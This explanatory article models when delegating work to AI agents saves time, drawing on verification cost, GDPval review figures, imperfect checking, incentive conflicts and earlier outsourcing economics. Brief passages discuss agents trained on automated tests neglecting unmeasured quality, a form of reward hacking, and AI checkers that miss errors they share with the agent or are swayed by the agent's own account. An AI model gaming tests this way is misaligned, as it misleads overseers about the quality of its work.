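# Verification cost and when delegating work to AI agents pays

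## When handing a task to an AI agent saves time

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. A person might ask one to write and test software, pull figures out of two hundred contracts, or draft a legal memo. Delegation means that the agent produces the result while a person or firm remains responsible for it. Someone therefore has to check whether the result is good enough to use, which also takes time.

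AI agents have made work quick and easy to produce but have done less to make it easy to check. So whether delegating a task saves time depends largely on how long the result takes to check. People often simplify this to a rule that a task should be handed over only when checking the result takes much less time than producing it.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most sweeping version of the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the spread of agents depends on the cost of automating a task, which falls quickly as computing power grows, and the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. They conclude that the human capacity to check will limit growth. They also claim that the first popular AI products clustered where people can verify the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. That is plausible, but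 they don't measure it, and those products may have been what the models of the day did well.

Keles (2025) had already applied the idea to code in *Verifiability is the Limit*. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei extended it to a claim about which tasks AI systems learn most easily. In an article from MIT Sloan, the economist John Horton framed it for managers as a question of how easily a person can tell whether the output is accurate. Wu (2026) presented it in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* at a town hall on the future of work that the California state senator Josh Becker held in July 2026.

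### The break-even condition

The simplest version needs four quantities:

- H is the time a person would need to do the task without the agent.
- S is the time it takes to specify the task and wait for a draft.
- V is the time it takes to check the draft.
- p is the chance that the draft is acceptable.

Suppose that checking is perfect, so that the person catches every bad draft and never rejects a good one. Suppose also that the person throws a bad draft away and does the task by hand. Every delegated task then costs S + V, and a share 1 − p of them costs another H on top. The expected time is S + V + (1 − p)H. Delegation saves time when this is less than H, which simplifies to

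S + V < pH.

The left side is the time the person spends instructing, waiting and checking. The right side is the manual work that acceptable drafts replace, on average. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker's choice with the same parts: the cost of running the AI, the cost of checking, and the cost of redoing by hand whatever the check catches. If the check catches everything, the paper's cost formula becomes this one.

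Suppose a task takes an hour by hand (H = 60 minutes), specifying it and waiting take 5 minutes, and four drafts in five are acceptable (p = 0.8). If the check takes 10 minutes, delegation takes an average of 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, less than half the time. If the check takes 45 minutes and the agent is just as good, delegation takes 5 + 45 + 12 = 62 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task by hand.

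Here the check can take up to 43 minutes before delegation loses time. That is 72% of H, which hardly counts as "much cheaper". The slogan has no fixed value behind it, because the permitted V moves with p. With H and S as before:

| Chance of an acceptable draft (p) | Longest check that breaks even | As a share of H |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52 minutes | 87% |
| 80% | 43 minutes | 72% |
| 50% | 25 minutes | 42% |
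| 20% | 7 minutes | 12% |

Someone who wants to save half an hour on this task at p = 0.8, rather than just break even, has to finish the check within 13 minutes, and the slogan is decent advice for that purpose.

People often ask the agent to try again instead of redoing a failed draft by hand. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) assume that a worker keeps prompting and checking until an attempt succeeds, which takes (S + V)/p on average. Setting that below H gives the same inequality, but the expected times differ. With the 10-minute check, the expected time is about 19 minutes if the worker retries and 27 if they redo failed drafts by hand. The retry version assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An agent that lacks some fact about the client will probably go wrong the same way each time, so the person checks several failed drafts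 and then does the task by hand anyway.

Better agents help only up to a point, because even with p = 1 the person still spends S + V. The speed-up can therefore never exceed H/(S + V), as Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*. In the invented example, that limit is four times with the short check and 1.2 times with the long one. The limit is useful for judging headline claims. OpenAI reported that its models could complete some of the tasks in GDPval, its test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. SmartBrief's *The AI management advantage will decide the next productivity race* repeats OpenAI's own warning that this figure leaves out human oversight, iteration and fitting the result into existing systems. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship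 model of 2025, to 3.6 times.

Waiting matters less than the formula suggests, because a person can do something else while the agent runs. Clifford's *Agentics*, a guest post by a co-founder of the AI tools company Nori, describes using agents to build five software features in parallel. The person still has to check each draft, though. Someone who runs twenty agents at once can cut the waiting time per task to almost nothing but will spend 200 minutes on twenty 10-minute checks. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that a manager who can judge one agent's output well doesn't have enough hours to judge the output of a hundred.

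### Mollick's rule

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, offers managers a rule with three variables in *Management as AI superpower*, a post on his newsletter, One Useful Thing. The variables are "human baseline time", "probability of success" and "AI process time", which covers requesting, waiting for and evaluating an output. They correspond to H, p and S + V.

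In his small example, a task takes one hour to do and thirty minutes to check, and he would give it to the AI only if the probability of success is very high. With five minutes of prompting, delegation already breaks even at a 58% chance of success, though at 90% it saves only 19 minutes.

His larger example uses GDPval, where experts needed an average of seven hours per task. He assumes a one-hour check and sets p at 72%, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, tied or beat the human expert. He estimates an average saving of three hours. The condition above gives 0.72 × 7 − 1, or about four hours, before prompting time, so he seems to have allowed about an hour for prompting. An hour may be too little for the check, since Lijo's limit of 3.6 times implies nearly two hours of review on a seven-hour task. With that longer review, the saving would still be about three hours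 if prompting is quick.

The 72% is the less reliable input because it comes from judges comparing the AI's work with an expert's, which doesn't show whether the work is usable as is. A draft can be good enough to use even if judges prefer the expert's, and a draft that ties can contain a fault that someone has to fix.

Mollick suggests three ways to improve the odds: give better instructions, get better at evaluating and giving feedback, and make outputs easier to evaluate. He adds that subject expertise helps with all three. It does, but it also lowers H, so an expert has less manual work to save. For a novice, H may be very large, or may be the price of hiring somebody. The formula then strongly favours delegation, but it assumes perfect checking, which is least plausible for a novice.

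### Why some tasks are cheap to check

Dividing the break-even condition by H gives V/H < p − S/H, so V/H, the time needed to check the work relative to the time needed to do it, must be less than p. This ratio varies greatly between tasks.

Wei's examples cover the range of V/H. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, because the solver must try many candidates, but almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, so V/H is close to 1, and delegation can't save time at any p unless there is a faster way to check, such as a calculator, which would also make the agent unnecessary. The facts in an essay can take longer to check than the essay took to write. Wei cites Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it.

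John D. Cook's blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an extreme example from cryptography. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Cook concludes that an unreliable generative AI system is fine if checking its output is far easier than producing it. The formula gives a similar result. If H is ten hours and S + V is ten minutes, delegation saves time even if only one draft in fifty is right.

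Preparation can make a task's output easier to check. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and that good test cases spare a programmer from reading code line by line. Somebody has to prepare the key or the tests, so this is most worthwhile when they can be reused to check many drafts. Agents can help with the preparation too. Clifford reports that, while building a tool for terminal programs, he spent about two extra hours adding automated checks that run the program on random inputs every night. If that experience is typical, verification cost is easier to reduce than Catalini and colleagues suppose.

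But Clifford also says that people learn where a program is fragile by writing it, so they lack that knowledge when they check a program they delegated. V can therefore be higher than they would estimate from checking their own work. He thinks the worst tasks to delegate are those that take a long time both to do and to check, because people are tempted to keep trying in the hope that the agent will succeed in an hour.

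The effect of task length is less clear. Mollick argues that a ten-hour task could justify several hours of working with the AI, provided the AI can do a competent job. William J. Bowman, in *Against Vibes* (2026), predicts that usefulness may fall as tasks grow more complex, since a probabilistic system is less likely to satisfy many requirements at once. Mollick's argument concerns the length of the task, H, and Bowman's concerns the chance of success, p. A ten-hour task leaves eight hours for specifying and checking at p = 0.8, but only two at p = 0.2. Whether longer tasks leave more time for this work depends on how quickly p falls as H rises, which will differ from one kind of work to another.

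Letting an AI run several steps in a row and checking only the last output can also save time. In a numerical example from Demirer and colleagues, a worker who decides step by step whether to use the AI would do two of three steps by hand and take 35.4 units of time in total. Giving all three steps to the AI with one check at the end takes 15.6, even though the AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time. The saving depends on their assumption that the final output takes the same time to check however many unseen steps lie behind it. This seems optimistic for a report that rests on an unchecked data analysis, and they acknowledge that checking time could grow with the length of the chain.

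### What "checking" covers

A sudoku is an unusually simple case because its rules cover everything the solver wants, and whoever wants the solution can check it. In most work, V combines three separate questions.

**Does the result meet the specification?** The specification is the written statement of what is wanted, in words, tests or a formal language. Comparing the result with it is the part of checking that machines do best. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes markets in which agents hire other agents and this comparison triggers payment and assigns liability. The paper also acknowledges that people can disagree about subjective tasks even with a precise rubric, and that errors may appear long after everyone has marked the task complete.

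A specification may leave out part of the intent, which is everything the person wanted. Wei says that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that photos load, but nobody can tell by clicking around whether the site leaks private messages or will survive a million users, and the owner surely cares about both. As Clifford puts it, "you cannot verify an implementation if you don't know its intent". An estimate of V that covers only the written requirements will be too low.

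The break-even condition assumes that the person who delegates a task also bears all the consequences. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft without checking it and finishes in six. Measured by time, the second analyst is far more productive, but whoever later relies on the brief has to deal with the wrong figures.

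Huang and colleagues show that a worker who rationally weighs effort against risk can still check an AI agent's work less than the institution would like. In their example, a failed task means a loss of 6 units for the worker and 12 for the institution, so the worker has less reason to check. Delegation can then benefit the worker and harm the institution. Catalini and colleagues extend this concern to whole economies, in which firms keep the gains from unchecked work and spread the losses across society.

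In the hypothetical one-hour task, a worker who skips the check spends 5 minutes and appears to save 55. But one draft in five is faulty, and if each fault takes a colleague five hours to undo, that adds an average of 60 minutes per task. The firm then spends 65 minutes on an hour's work. With the ten-minute check, it would spend an average of 27 minutes, but all of that would be the worker's time.

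## How much checking is worth paying for

Using the break-even condition requires measuring how long the work and the checking take, which OpenAI did for its GDPval test. The tasks ask for the documents, spreadsheets, slide decks and design files that professionals give to clients and managers. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI model's deliverable with a human one. Neither was labeled, though some models may have been recognizable by their style.

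### GDPval's review arithmetic

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports averages for 220 of its tasks. Experts took 404 minutes to do a task by hand, and graders took 109 minutes to review a deliverable. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders rated it better than the expert's version 39% of the time.

One of their scenarios, in which an expert tries the model once and redoes a failed draft by hand, is the calculation behind the break-even condition, with H = 404, V = 109, S = 4.5 and p = 0.39. The expected time is

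S + V + (1 − p)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The expert saves 44 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. Delegation breaks even when p equals (S + V)/H, which is 113.5/404, or about 28%. Even if every draft were acceptable, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes per task, which limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times.

The figure of "roughly a hundred times faster", which Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated, comes from dividing the expert's time by the model's running time. On that measure GPT-5 is 90 times faster than an expert, and GPT-4o, an older and much weaker model, is 327 times faster. But only 12.5% of GPT-4o's drafts beat the expert's. An expert who reviews one draft and redoes the failures works at 0.87 times their normal speed, so they would be faster without the model. Retrying slows them further, to 0.46 times normal speed with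 unlimited retries, because each attempt takes about 110 minutes and has only a one-in-eight chance of saving the 404 minutes the expert would need to do the task. GPT-5's success rate is above break-even, so retrying raises its speed-up from 1.12 to 1.39.

The results for cost are similar. A task takes $361 of expert time to do and $86 to review. With review included, giving GPT-5 one try is 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do the task, compared with 474 times cheaper without review.

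These figures are rough, with errors in both directions. The 39% is probably too low a value for p. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, they judged about 29% bad or catastrophic, 23% better than the human version, and the rest acceptable but weaker. If about 71% of the losing drafts are usable, p rises to roughly 0.82 and the speed-up to 2.2.

The 109 minutes may also be too high. Graders had to read the request and its reference files from scratch, while the person who delegates a task already knows them. But graders only had to say which deliverable they preferred, and someone who has to sign the work may check it more carefully.

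Two other simplifications make the formula overstate the time saved. It multiplies the average success rate by the average task length, but the models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Failed drafts therefore account for a larger share of the hours than of the tasks. If the success rate weighted by hours were 30%, the saving would shrink from 44 minutes to 8. The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's requests came with full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length.

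Later models score much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists the share of tasks on which each of several models beat or tied the expert. The table below applies the same formula to some of those scores, keeping GPT-5's running time and the 109-minute review.

| Model | Success rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, retrying | Share of time spent on review, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 30% |
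| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 62% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 96% |

The first row may not be strictly comparable, because Patwardhan and colleagues define their rate as the share of drafts rated better than the expert's, without mentioning ties. Still, the pattern supports the argument about verification cost. Review takes less than a third of the expert's time with GPT-5 and nearly two thirds with GPT-5.5. At GPT-5.5's success rate, halving the review time would save about 54 minutes per task, almost as much as the 61 minutes that a flawless model would save.

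There is no equivalent figure here for OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, ran its own version of GDPval and scored Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores are Elo ratings, which compare models with one another and don't give the success rate against experts used in the formula.

### When the check misses errors

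The GDPval formula assumes that a 109-minute review catches every bad draft. Real reviewers are less reliable, and two human experts comparing the same pair of deliverables agree only 71% of the time. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or nearly 2% of all its drafts, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

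Lijo, an independent researcher, published a model of imperfect checking in October 2026, as a preprint without peer review. It treats checking as a search. Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability q, and that finding an error takes κ minutes on average. Then the chance that a check of V minutes finds it is

1 − e^(−V/κ).

If κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors, a ten-minute check finds 86%, and a twenty-minute check finds 98%. Each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before.

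An error that the checker finds costs R minutes to repair. An escaped error, one that gets past the check, costs c minutes to deal with later. The person wants to minimise the total of checking, repairs and escaped errors:

V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + q e^(−V/κ) c.

The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly q/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, or in other words if q is above

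q† = κ/(c − R).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and an escaped error costs 600, or ten hours. That gives q† = 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the agent is wrong less often than that, checking wastes time. If it is wrong more often, the person should check for κ ln(q/q†) minutes, at which point another minute would cost more than it saves. With the same numbers:

| Drafts with an error (q) | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error | Total expected minutes, including later costs |
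|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | 0.85% | 26 |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 18 |
| 3% | 6 minutes | 0.85% | 12 |
| 1% | 1 minute | 0.85% | 6 |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3 |

The third column, the escape rate, hardly changes. As the agent improves, the person spends less time checking, so about the same share of drafts goes out with an error. A better model speeds up the work but doesn't lower the escape rate until its error rate drops below q†. Below that point, nobody checks and every remaining error escapes. Making checking easier does lower the escape rate, and halving κ roughly halves q† and cuts the escape rate to 0.42%. The escape rate also falls if errors become more expensive, because longer checks are then worthwhile.

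This result depends on the search formula. With other detection curves, Lijo found that the escape rate drifts as the agent improves. If the person stops checking after finding one error, the escape rate rises slightly, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts contain an error to 0.84% when 2% do. The result also requires the person to know the true error rate and care about costs that may fall on somebody else.

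The first of those two conditions is easy to violate. Suppose the agent is wrong 30% of the time and the person believes it is wrong 3% of the time. They check for 6 minutes instead of 18 and spend less time on repairs, which saves about 12 minutes. But 8.5% of their drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%, which adds about 46 minutes of lost time later per task. They lose about 34 minutes overall, but timing the task would show only the 12-minute gain.

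Misplaced distrust loses much less time than misplaced trust. Someone who mistakes a 3% error rate for 30% checks for 12 minutes too long but also catches a few more errors, so the net loss is about 7 minutes. A person who doesn't know how reliable an agent is should therefore assume it is less reliable than it seems.

Lijo found the expected pattern in an experiment with an AI reviewer of figures from company filings, but testing it on people is harder. The closest evidence comes from a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo divides the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5 extra wrong answers per hundred and concludes that the AI saved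 time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have sensibly decided that avoiding a wrong answer in an experiment wasn't worth much checking. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### When the checker's interests differ from the employer's

Huang and colleagues drop the assumption that the person counts everyone's costs, and they also allow for mistakes that the worker makes when working by hand. The worker chooses d, the chance of delegating a task, and s, the effort put into checking. The chance that the task succeeds is

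(1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w].

Here p_w and p_a are the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right, and φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s catches an AI error. The last term covers cases where the AI is wrong, the worker notices and then redoes the task correctly. The worker's cost is

(1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w],

where C_w is the effort of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking.

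Both equations are straight lines in d. If delegating a little makes the worker better off, delegating everything makes them better off still, so the best choice is always to do every task by hand, delegate every task and check, or delegate every task without checking. A tiny change in ability can switch the best choice from one of these to another.

In the paper's default example, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. If the worker is bad at spotting AI errors, delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten points. This lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 units, so delegating is worthwhile if doing the task by hand takes more effort than that. A worker whose manual effort is 1.3 units does everything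 by hand, while a nearly identical worker whose effort is 1.5 delegates everything and checks nothing. The second worker's employer loses 2.6 units from extra failures and gains 0.45 from the saved effort.

A worker getting better at checking can also harm the employer. If manual effort costs 1 unit, the worker does the task by hand until their skill at catching errors passes a threshold, then delegates everything and checks it fairly hard. At that point they still catch only about a third of the AI's errors, so the success rate drops from 75% to 74%. The worker is no worse off, because the saved effort makes up for the failures, but the employer has more at stake and loses.

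An improved AI can have the same effect. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who delegates without checking loses only 0.7 units from extra failures. A poor checker who used to do the work by hand, at an effort of 1 unit, now delegates without checking. The success rate falls from 75% to 70%, even though the AI has improved and nobody has misjudged it. In Lijo's model, a better AI never makes a well-informed checker's total worse, because that person counts the later costs in full.

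Employers can respond by giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success, or by rewarding checking where they can observe it. Huang and colleagues find that the effects of both depend on the worker's abilities.

The researchers also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. With the AI, the clinician's average time fell by about a third, and the number of fully correct readings fell from 17 to 15. The two-reading difference could easily be chance, and the researchers present this as a way to map data to the model rather than a test of it.

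### The cost curves and four zones of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini and colleagues ask the same question about a whole economy. They give each task two costs, which in simplified form are:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Feedback delay is the time it takes for the truth about a result to come out, so checking is expensive when errors surface late. It pays to automate a task if the cost to automate is below a person's wage. Verification is affordable if it costs less than the task's verification budget, which is the most a firm would pay for safety on that task. These two limits divide all tasks into four zones:

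| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The paper's main concern is the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm can profit from using agents even though it can't afford to check what they do.

They expect this zone to grow for two reasons. First, as computing power increases, more tasks become cheap to automate. Second, people learn to check work well by doing it, including the routine work that agents take over first. In the model, long-run experience is proportional to the time people spend practising. If automation halves that time and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves, and the cost of verifying every task doubles if wages stay the same. Simulated practice could make up the difference if somebody paid for it.

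Hiring more experienced checkers doesn't necessarily lower the cost of checking. In this model, a checker with twice the experience works twice as fast, but wages may rise faster than experience. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, doubling a checker's experience makes each check about 40% more expensive.

Catalini and colleagues choose the shapes of both cost curves and don't estimate them from data, so we can't tell from the model how many real tasks lie in each zone or how quickly tasks are moving between them.

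The verification cost also doesn't depend on how often the agent is wrong. An agent that errs once in ten thousand tasks costs as much to verify as one that errs half the time, and the task stays in the Runaway Risk Zone either way. In Lijo's model, by contrast, the more accurate agent may not need checking at all. Catalini and colleagues account for errors separately, multiplying the amount of unverified work by the degree to which agents have drifted from what people intended. If the agents haven't drifted, unverified work does no harm. The size of the zone therefore shows how much work goes unchecked, but not how much damage results.

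### Whether an AI checker removes the problem

If human checking time is the bottleneck, an obvious solution is to have another AI system do the checking. Suppose 10% of an agent's drafts contain an error and an AI checker catches 80% of errors. Then 2% of drafts go out with an error, and no person has spent any time checking them. A second, equally good checker would cut that to 0.4%, provided it missed errors independently of the first.

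Now suppose that half of the errors come from blind spots that the checker shares with the agent. Perhaps both misread the same clause because they learned from similar text. The checker misses all of these errors, which affect 5% of drafts. It still catches 80% of the others, missing errors in another 1% of drafts, so 6% of drafts get through with errors. A second checker with the same blind spots only reduces this to 5.2%, and no number of further checkers with those blind spots would bring it below 5%.

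The shared errors also mislead anyone who relies on the checker. Suppose a person reviews the drafts the AI checker has passed, with the same costs as in Lijo's example. They believe 2% of the drafts are still wrong, so they check for about 4 minutes. In fact 6% are wrong, and about 2.5% of drafts go out with an error. Without the AI checker, the same person would have checked for 12 minutes and let through 0.85%. This assumes that the errors the AI checker misses are as easy for a person to find as any others, though they may be harder.

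Catalini and colleagues make the same argument for the whole economy. In their model, using AI to verify AI makes more work look verified while agents drift further from what people want, because the checker and the agent fail on the same cases. They represent this with a penalty, which they assume is large but don't measure.

GDPval offers some indirect evidence. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to turn its finished files into images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. But the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 missed the remaining errors or couldn't fix them.

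The self-check was still useful. Together with the other instructions in the prompt, it raised the share of drafts that beat the expert's draft by five percentage points. According to the review formula, that saves about 20 minutes of expert time per task, with almost no human effort. An AI checker that removes some errors saves time even if it shares many of the drafting model's blind spots, as long as people don't assume it has removed the rest.

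GDPval also has an automated grader, which agrees with human experts on which deliverable is better 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. These rates don't measure how often the grader misses faults that the model also missed when it wrote the draft, and OpenAI still recommends human graders.

A checker can also make mistakes because of what it reads. Lijo cites 2026 work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which AI judges gave too much weight to earlier scores even after a warning to disregard them. In another 2026 study, by Alexopoulos and colleagues, warning AI code reviewers about misleading information about the code was not enough, but they found faults again once the researchers removed it. Withholding the agent's own account of its work from the checker may therefore do more good than telling the checker to be sceptical.

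None of these results gives the share of errors that an agent and its checker have in common, so the "half" in the example is only an illustration. A firm can estimate its own figure by having people audit a sample of the drafts the AI checker passed. In the example, a hundred such drafts would contain about six errors if the agent and checker share blind spots and about two if they don't. Planting errors is less informative because they may not resemble the agent's own mistakes.

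### When delegation pays without a cheap check

The claim that delegation pays only when checking is cheap has several exceptions. One is that errors can be rare enough, or cheap enough, for nobody to need to check. If the person skips the check, the expected cost is S + qc, and delegation saves time when

S + qc < H.

The time needed for checking doesn't affect whether unchecked delegation saves time. Suppose a task would take a person one hour, prompting an agent takes five minutes, and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Delegating without checking then saves time if fewer than about 9% of drafts contain an error. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time takes an average of 35 minutes per task, including time lost to errors. If an error wastes only half an hour, an agent that is wrong half the time takes an average of 20 minutes. Errors matter little in a list of product name ideas, for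 example, because people can ignore the bad ones.

The exception for rare errors is hard to use because a firm has to know q. Lijo calculates that being confident an agent's error rate is below 0.85% requires hundreds of audited drafts without a single error. If each check takes a day, that is hundreds of days of work, so the exception is mostly available to firms that have already paid for a lot of checking or that learn about errors in other ways, such as from customers.

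People also make mistakes, so only the agent's additional errors count against delegating. If a person would get this one-hour task wrong 4% of the time and the agent 5%, the extra errors add an average of 6 minutes per task, and delegating without checking saves 49 minutes. If the agent is more accurate than the person, delegating without checking improves the work and saves time. Lijo's figure for the consultants is also based on additional errors, since it compares their wrong answers with those of consultants who had no AI.

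Delegation also looks better where somebody would have checked the human's work anyway. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their formula leaves out the time it takes to review an expert's deliverable, although professionals commonly review their own work or have a supervisor do so. If this review also takes 109 minutes, work by hand takes 513 minutes instead of 404. The break-even success rate then falls from 28% to 22%, and the maximum speed-up rises from 3.6 to 4.5, because the work is now reviewed whether a human or the AI does it.

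The last exception is a task the person could do only very slowly or not at all. Huang and colleagues find that some workers who fall below the employer's standard by hand can meet it with AI. With their default numbers, a worker whose manual effort is 4 units falls just short. If that worker is good at catching errors, delegating and checking cuts the effort to about 1.3 units and raises the success rate from 75% to 79%, which comfortably meets the standard. But the slower the worker is by hand, the better they have to be at checking. A manager who can't build a financial model may still be able to tell when one is wrong, but a beginner usually can't.

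Some people can neither do the task nor check it, like someone who wants to understand a letter in a language they can't read. If they can't afford a translator, they can either use an AI or leave the letter unread. Suppose that understanding the letter correctly is worth two hours of their time, a serious misunderstanding would lose them ten hours, and using the AI takes five minutes. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, they gain 43 minutes on average. If it is wrong one time in five, they lose 29 minutes on average and would be better off leaving the letter unread.

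## Outsourcing by firms, cities and prisons before AI

People had trouble checking delegated work long before AI agents existed. Manufacturers hire salespeople they can't follow around all day, and cities pay companies to run services that officials seldom see. Economists have studied how buyers respond, and their findings only partly support the argument about verification cost. When results are hard to measure, buyers often still delegate the work, but they change whom they hire and what they pay for.

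### How buyers cope with costly measurement

The economist Yoram Barzel used oranges to explain who measures quality in a market (*Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, 1982). A buyer who wants juice can easily weigh an orange but has to guess how much juice it holds. If a grocer charges the same price for every orange in a bin, customers will pick through it for the best ones. A customer who wants only the top quarter has to inspect about four oranges for each one they buy, and later customers inspect many of the same oranges again. If the grocer sorts the oranges just finely enough that picking isn't worth the trouble, each orange needs only one inspection. Barzel concludes that when measuring costs both sides the same, competition pushes the job onto the seller.

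An AI provider can likewise test a model once for thousands of customers. But it can't know what each customer wanted from a particular draft, so customers still have to do some of the checking themselves.

Barzel explains several ordinary business practices as ways to avoid repeated inspection. Under a warranty, buyers find defects by using the product, which is usually less work than searching for them in the shop. Publishers who pay royalties don't have to research how well a book will sell before they buy it. A canner that keeps its peas the same from year to year saves customers from testing them every season, and customers trust the label because one bad can would hurt sales of every product sold under it.

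An employer can also pay for input instead of output. If the employer knows roughly what an hour of careful work produces, monitoring the hours may cost less than valuing the result. When a product passes through several workers and is hard to value until the end, each worker would have to check all the earlier work if they were separate businesses. Barzel hypothesises that firms exist partly so that one organisation can do this monitoring for everybody. Separate firms then trade with each other at the points where output is easy to measure.

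Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) that when two people load heavy cargo together, the total weight doesn't show how hard each of them worked. Somebody has to watch them, and that person may shirk too. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was to let that person keep whatever is left after paying everyone else, which gives them a reason to watch well.

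Barzel supports his account with casual observations and says that he ran no serious tests. This is a weakness, because one could explain almost any arrangement afterwards by saying that measurement must have been costly. A fair test needs to assess how hard measurement is without inferring it from the buyer's decision.

### Why strong pay for the measured part can backfire

Many jobs have one part that is easy to measure and another that isn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even if the measure is perfectly accurate for the part of the job it covers.

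The reason is that a worker's attention is limited. Suppose a builder will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is split between care and speed. The homeowner can measure speed but not care, and values x hours spent on either at 100√x dollars. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner asks for four hours of each and gets $400 of value. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the builder has no reason to spend any time on care. Even if the bonus persuades the builder to work ten hours, the homeowner pays more for work worth only 100√10, or about $316.

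The result depends on how much the unmeasured part matters. If x hours of care were worth only 20√x dollars, the best division of eight hours would produce about $288 of value. The bonus would add about $28, so it would be worth offering if it cost less than that.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, and they think this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. They see a similar pattern in fast food. Franchisees of chains like McDonald's paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically got no explicit bonus. Franchisees also benefit from the store's long-term value, so they have a reason to look after it even with strong incentives to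 sell. A hired manager might neglect the store if all their pay depended on this month's sales.

Besides weakening bonuses, an employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restrict what else a worker may do during working hours. Both methods carry over quite well to AI agents. A firm can have an agent do the calculations in a report and leave the advice to a person, and it can limit which files and systems the agent can change.

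The fixed wage carries over less well to AI agents. It works in the economic model because people will do some decent work without a reward for each result. An AI agent's habits come from its training, and if developers reward it for passing automated tests, that reward acts like the builder's bonus for speed.

### Which sales and city jobs stay in-house

The marketing scholar Erin Anderson tested the idea on manufacturers, which can sell through their own employees or through independent representatives who work for commission. *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (Anderson, 1985) used data from 13 makers of electronic components, covering 159 American sales districts. The harder it was to evaluate a salesperson's performance, the more likely the firm was to employ its salespeople and supervise them. Company size, the amount of travel and the importance of key accounts made no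 difference.

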